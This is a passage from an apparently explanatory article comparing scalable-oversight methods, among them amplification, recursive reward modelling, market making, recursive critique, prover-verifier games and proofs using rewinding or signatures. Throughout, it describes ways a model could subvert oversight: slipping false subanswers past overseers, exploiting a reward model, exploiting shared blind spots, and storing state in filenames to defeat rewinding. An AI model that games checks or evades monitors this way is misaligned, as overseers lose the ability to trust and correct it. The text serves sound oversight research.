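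The test would then have to vary the depth of the tree. A single false answer planted deeper has to go uncorrected at more levels, so it is less likely to reach the top.

Accidental errors behave differently because a deeper tree has more places for them to occur. If each overseer combines ten subanswers and each false one has a 20% chance of changing the conclusion, a small error rate roughly doubles at every level (10 × 0.2 = 2). If the chance is 5%, the error rate roughly halves. An attack in a document that many copies of the model read can also enter through many branches at once, so it may succeed more often in deeper trees even if the effect of a single lie would shrink with depth.

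Testing very deep trees directly would take a lot of resources, but researchers may be able to estimate the effect of errors from smaller tests. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined the measurements to predict the effect on the whole system. Their predicted ranking of the effects had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps.

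An attacker would choose the false answers most likely to escape detection, so tests with ready-made errors probably underestimate the danger. Debate researchers have trained models to persuade a judge and counted the wrong verdicts, but none of the experiments on decomposed tasks described here trained a model to get false subanswers past an overseer. The recent studies with planted errors also left out distillation, so they can't show whether the next model would learn a false answer that got through once.

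## How do other oversight methods deal with the same problem?

Researchers have proposed several other ways to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't judge well unaided. Most of these methods also leave part of the checking to models that could steer the result, and they differ mainly in who would notice if a model did so.

### Recursive reward modelling

In reward modelling, people rate a model's outputs, and trainers build a second model that predicts those ratings and supplies the reward. This works only while people can tell good outputs from bad. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed extending reward modelling step by step in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Trainers start with an agent, A₁, whose work people can rate alone. A₁ then helps people rate the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which helps them rate A₃, and so on.

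Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to produce one rating would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel. Leike and colleagues regard the method as a form of amplification that uses rewards instead of imitation. But people split up the evaluation of the work, while the agent can do the work itself in any way. On the drug question, the agent would answer directly, and assistants would report whether it had quoted the trials correctly and whether those trials were sound.

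An assistant can therefore influence what the next agent learns just by overlooking something. Suppose the assistants always catch misquoted results but never notice that researchers switched outcome measures. Misquoting lowers the agent's reward, so training removes it. Relying on studies with switched measures makes the evidence look stronger and isn't penalized, so training makes it more common. Leike and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the list of things to assess has to be exhaustive. They suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions, which helps only if the two agents overlook different things.

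They left open whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next. Using several assistants on the same evaluation might reduce the mistakes, and so might training agents to look for earlier ones. If the errors stay small, each well-behaved agent helps to produce another. But the person does a smaller share of the evaluation at each step.

The agent in training can also exploit the reward model directly. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers stopped updating the reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's predicted score kept rising while the real game score fell sharply. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that people would need tools to look for deception inside both the reward model and the agent.

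### Market making

Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, uses one model to predict a person's opinion and another to change it. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. A model, M, predicts how a person will answer the question at the end of the procedure.
2. An adversary writes the argument that will change M's prediction the most.
3. M makes a new prediction, and the adversary tries again, for a fixed number of rounds.
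4. The person reads all the arguments and answers, and trainers use that answer to improve M.

Suppose M predicts that the person will give the drug a 70% chance of working. The adversary points out that study 41 switched its outcome measure, and M lowers its prediction to 55%. M would have done better to predict 55% from the start, so it learns to take such arguments into account before anyone makes them. Ideally, training ends when no argument can change its prediction. After training, developers discard the adversary and use M to answer questions.

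Unlike Bob, the adversary has no side to defend. If it moves M with a misleading argument, it can earn another reward by showing why the argument is misleading and moving M back. Once M predicts that the person will hear that explanation too, the misleading argument no longer moves it. The adversary also gets a separate reward for each argument, so it doesn't have to plan ahead as a debater does.

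But the procedure finds the answer a person would settle on, and that answer is wrong if a persuasive falsehood has no equally persuasive rebuttal. The person may also never settle on an answer. A commenter on Hubinger's post imagined someone estimating the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary says that it picked two at random, 20 and 30, so the total should be around 2,500. In fact, it picked two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. If some argument could always change the person's current answer, M has nothing stable to predict.

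The same commenter argued that market making can handle fewer problems than debate. The person has to reach the right answer from the arguments alone, so the whole case must be short enough to read, whereas a debate judge follows only the disputed branch. Hubinger suggested letting the adversary cite M's own answers to smaller questions, so that M's totals for two halves of a list support its total for the whole list. But answers can then support each other in a circle. M's claim that 2 + 5 = 8 could rest on its claim that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. Amplification has the same weakness if the subquestions aren't simpler than the original question. In debate, a debater could point out a circle this short.

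In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version in which one language model played both roles. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if three in a row were within 0.2 of each other. The questions covered facts, common sense and ethics. For Qwen models, the last prediction was on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the first. GPT models gained 1 to 3 points on four sets of questions and lost a point on the fifth. These results don't show how well the method resists manipulation, because Gho and colleagues assumed that both roles acted in good faith. Some of the gain may also come from giving a model several attempts at the same question.

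### Critiques of critiques

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether checking a critique is easier still. A critic compares two answers to a question and gives their own answer. Another critic compares two such critiques, and further levels can be added.

An experiment tested this with 32 graduates in China, using 64 questions per subject. In school mathematics, participants were right 66% of the time when they answered alone, 83% when they compared answers and 91% when they compared critiques. But each comparison of critiques draws on five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the comparison itself. A majority vote of five separate answers was right 82% of the time, so extra effort alone could explain almost two-thirds of the improvement.

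The participants then judged the work of Qwen models on questions too hard for most participants. On the mathematics questions, they scored 44% alone and 69% after comparing two answers from the larger model, which was right 63% of the time. They scored 70% when they also read the model's critiques of its answers, and 66% when its critiques of those critiques were added. That drop is only three questions, but there is no sign that further levels of critique help.

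Nobody tried to mislead the participants, and one model wrote all the material they judged. If that model never mentions switched outcome measures in its critiques, it probably won't mention them in its critiques of critiques. People save time by checking what the critiques mention, so they are least likely to find what the model leaves out.

A critic in training can also learn to invent flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to list their flaws and grade them 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had graded a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was

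1 − |verifier's grade − mathematicians' grade|.

A verifier that correctly scored a proof 0.5 received the full reward even if the flaw it described didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws are real and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward to zero. The meta-verifier's average score for the quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were also part of the verifier's reward.

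The proof writer also has to grade its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for its self-assessment. For a worthless proof, it can earn 0.24 by rating the proof worthless, but it earns nothing by rating it perfect. A false proof that fools the verifier can earn the full reward of 1, so the method still depends on the verifier finding the flaws.

Li and colleagues call this training debate-like, but the verifier gets no reward for defeating the proof writer, so it lacks Bob's incentive to condemn correct work. The meta-verifier also penalises false accusations, but it does much less about flaws that the verifier misses. In the last two rounds of training, models took over the grading from the mathematicians. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the flaws it reported. A proof with no confirmed flaws could get full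 marks, and the verifier then trained on that grade. If the verifier missed a flaw every time, it would learn to keep missing it.

Shao and colleagues found that the automatic grades agreed well with expert judgement. Experts also graded the finished system's best proofs and found complete solutions to 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition. Shared blind spots therefore can't have been very common on competition problems, but these are problems that experts can still grade.

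### One prover and no opponent

Debate needs an opponent who is able and willing to object. Some other methods have no opponent, only a prover that tries to convince a weaker verifier. In a prover-verifier game, trainers reward the prover for convincing the verifier, and the verifier for reaching correct verdicts. They can make the verifier harder to fool by sometimes having the prover argue for wrong answers. But the verifier learns from questions whose answers the trainers know, and it may be easier to fool on questions whose answers nobody knows.

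Interactive proofs, an older idea from cryptography, offer a mathematical guarantee instead. The verifier sends the prover random challenges designed so that a false claim is very unlikely to pass. The classical versions need an exact description of everything they check, which rules out human judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues let both the prover and the verifier consult human judgement as a black box. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work efficiently for every task. If the conclusion depends on every one of those judgements, the verifier has to check them all.

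Chen and colleagues therefore require the task to be robust, meaning that the conclusion stays the same if a small share of the answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for robust tasks has three steps:

1. The prover runs an agreed program that asks questions and combines the answers. It records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
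2. The prover uses a standard cryptographic method to show that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion.
3. The verifier picks a few entries at random and compares them with human judgement.

Suppose the program counts favourable drug studies, and the true number is either at least 66 or at most 33 out of 99. To get a false yes, the prover has to record at least 17 false answers. The probability that 16 random checks all miss them is at most (82/99)¹⁶, or about 5%.

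If the true number is 49, one false answer is enough, and 16 checks will find it only about 15% of the time. The verifier can't easily rule this out because robustness depends on the true answers, which it doesn't have. The sampling protocol from Li and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring how robust the stated answers are.

The program determines the subquestions, so the prover can't steer the result by choosing misleading ones, but whoever writes the program can. The method also requires that people know in principle how to do the task, and Chen and colleagues leave other tasks as an open problem. They haven't tested which real tasks are robust enough. They suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but this would leave shared biases in place.

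Another of their protocols needs only one check if the answers follow a polynomial of limited degree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the prover's line is wrong, a randomly chosen point will almost certainly reveal it. The same reasoning works for more complicated curves if there are enough points to choose from. Programmers can convert a database into this form. Human judgement would be hard to convert, because the random point may not correspond to any question a person could answer.

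### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptographic fingerprint with rewinding, which is possible only because the prover is a program. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks another. Cross-examination in debate also uses saved copies, but to make a debater clarify an ambiguous statement.

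Without a fingerprint or rewinding, a prover could claim 66 favourable studies, answer truthfully about whichever ones the verifier picked, and move its false answers to the rest. With rewinding, the prover doesn't know what else the verifier has asked. Each answer depends only on the saved state and the question, so the answers form a fixed list. The verifier then asks a few more questions to test whether that list leads to the claimed conclusion. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It also needs no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage now that AI systems are undermining some cryptographic assumptions.

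The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind, such as in filenames, as the OpenAI agents did. So the verifier has to control everything the prover can write to, including files and outside services.

Guan and colleagues measured how much checking their protocol requires on a task based on the 2018 debate experiment with handwritten digits. A program ran a small neural network on up to 67 million random six-pixel views of an image and reported whether most of the network's guesses matched a given digit. The verifier needed to check only about 76 guesses, however many the program used, because roughly 30% of all the guesses would have had to be false to change the result. It would accept a false result less than once in a trillion runs.

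With the largest program, checking took about an eighth as long as running the program directly, but producing the proof took about 60 times as long. The researchers had selected images with a clear majority. They note that for a simple count like this, the verifier could have sampled the views itself without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when the program processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, which the program in this test didn't do.

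### Checking an answer without seeing the evidence

An employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights, but has no right to see the worker's medical records. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked whether a verifier can check such a conclusion without learning the confidential data behind it.

They prove that no method can do this for every task, even if the verifier has much more time than the task itself takes. In a simplified version of their argument, a prover claims to know a secret molecule that passes every test in a laboratory. If the verifier never has the molecule tested, a prover with invented test results can send the same messages as an honest one. But the verifier can't have it tested without knowing what it is. Debate doesn't solve this. If both debaters know the secret, either can reveal it to the judge. If only one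 debater knows it, the other debater and the judge together are in the same position as a single verifier.

The problem disappears if whoever answers the questions digitally signs each answer. The laboratory signs every test result, and the prover proves cryptographically that it holds signed results supporting its conclusion, without revealing them. Chiesa and colleagues point out that this method needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust task. It could therefore handle the fragile arguments that other protocols reject. For example, a claim that all 99 studies are sound would need 99 signatures, and one missing signature would show that the claim was unsupported.

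But someone has to produce all those signatures. With spot checks, a model can predict how people would answer, and people judge only the entries the verifier picks. A model can't predict a signature, so if the answers come from people, they have to judge all 99 studies themselves. Signatures are more practical when the answers come from a database or a laboratory instrument. A signature also proves only who gave an answer. If a planted passage in study 41 persuades the signer that the drug works, the false answer will carry a valid signature.

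### The methods compared

| Method | Who splits the task | Who checks it | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The overseer, or a model imitating one | The overseer | The copies' answers and the overseer's choice of questions |
| Debate | The debaters | The opponent, then the judge | That the opponent can find flaws and will report them, and that the judge is right about the last claim |
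| Recursive reward modelling | People, with help from AI, split the evaluation | People and earlier AI assistants | The assistants, and that the list of things to assess is complete |
| Market making | The adversary chooses the arguments | A person who reads them all | That the person settles on the truth |
| Recursive self-critique | Nobody | A person who reads the model's critiques | That the critiques mention the important flaws |
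| Proof grading with a meta-verifier | Nobody | The verifier and the meta-verifier | The experts' original grades, and that the models don't share blind spots |
| Prover-verifier game | The prover | The trained verifier | That the verifier copes with new questions |
| Single-prover proof for robust tasks | An agreed program | The verifier, through random checks | The program, human judgement and the task's robustness |
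| Single-prover proof with rewinding | An agreed program | The verifier, through random checks | The same, and that the prover has no outside memory |
| Zero-knowledge proof with signed answers | An agreed program | The verifier, through signatures | The program, the signer and the cryptography |
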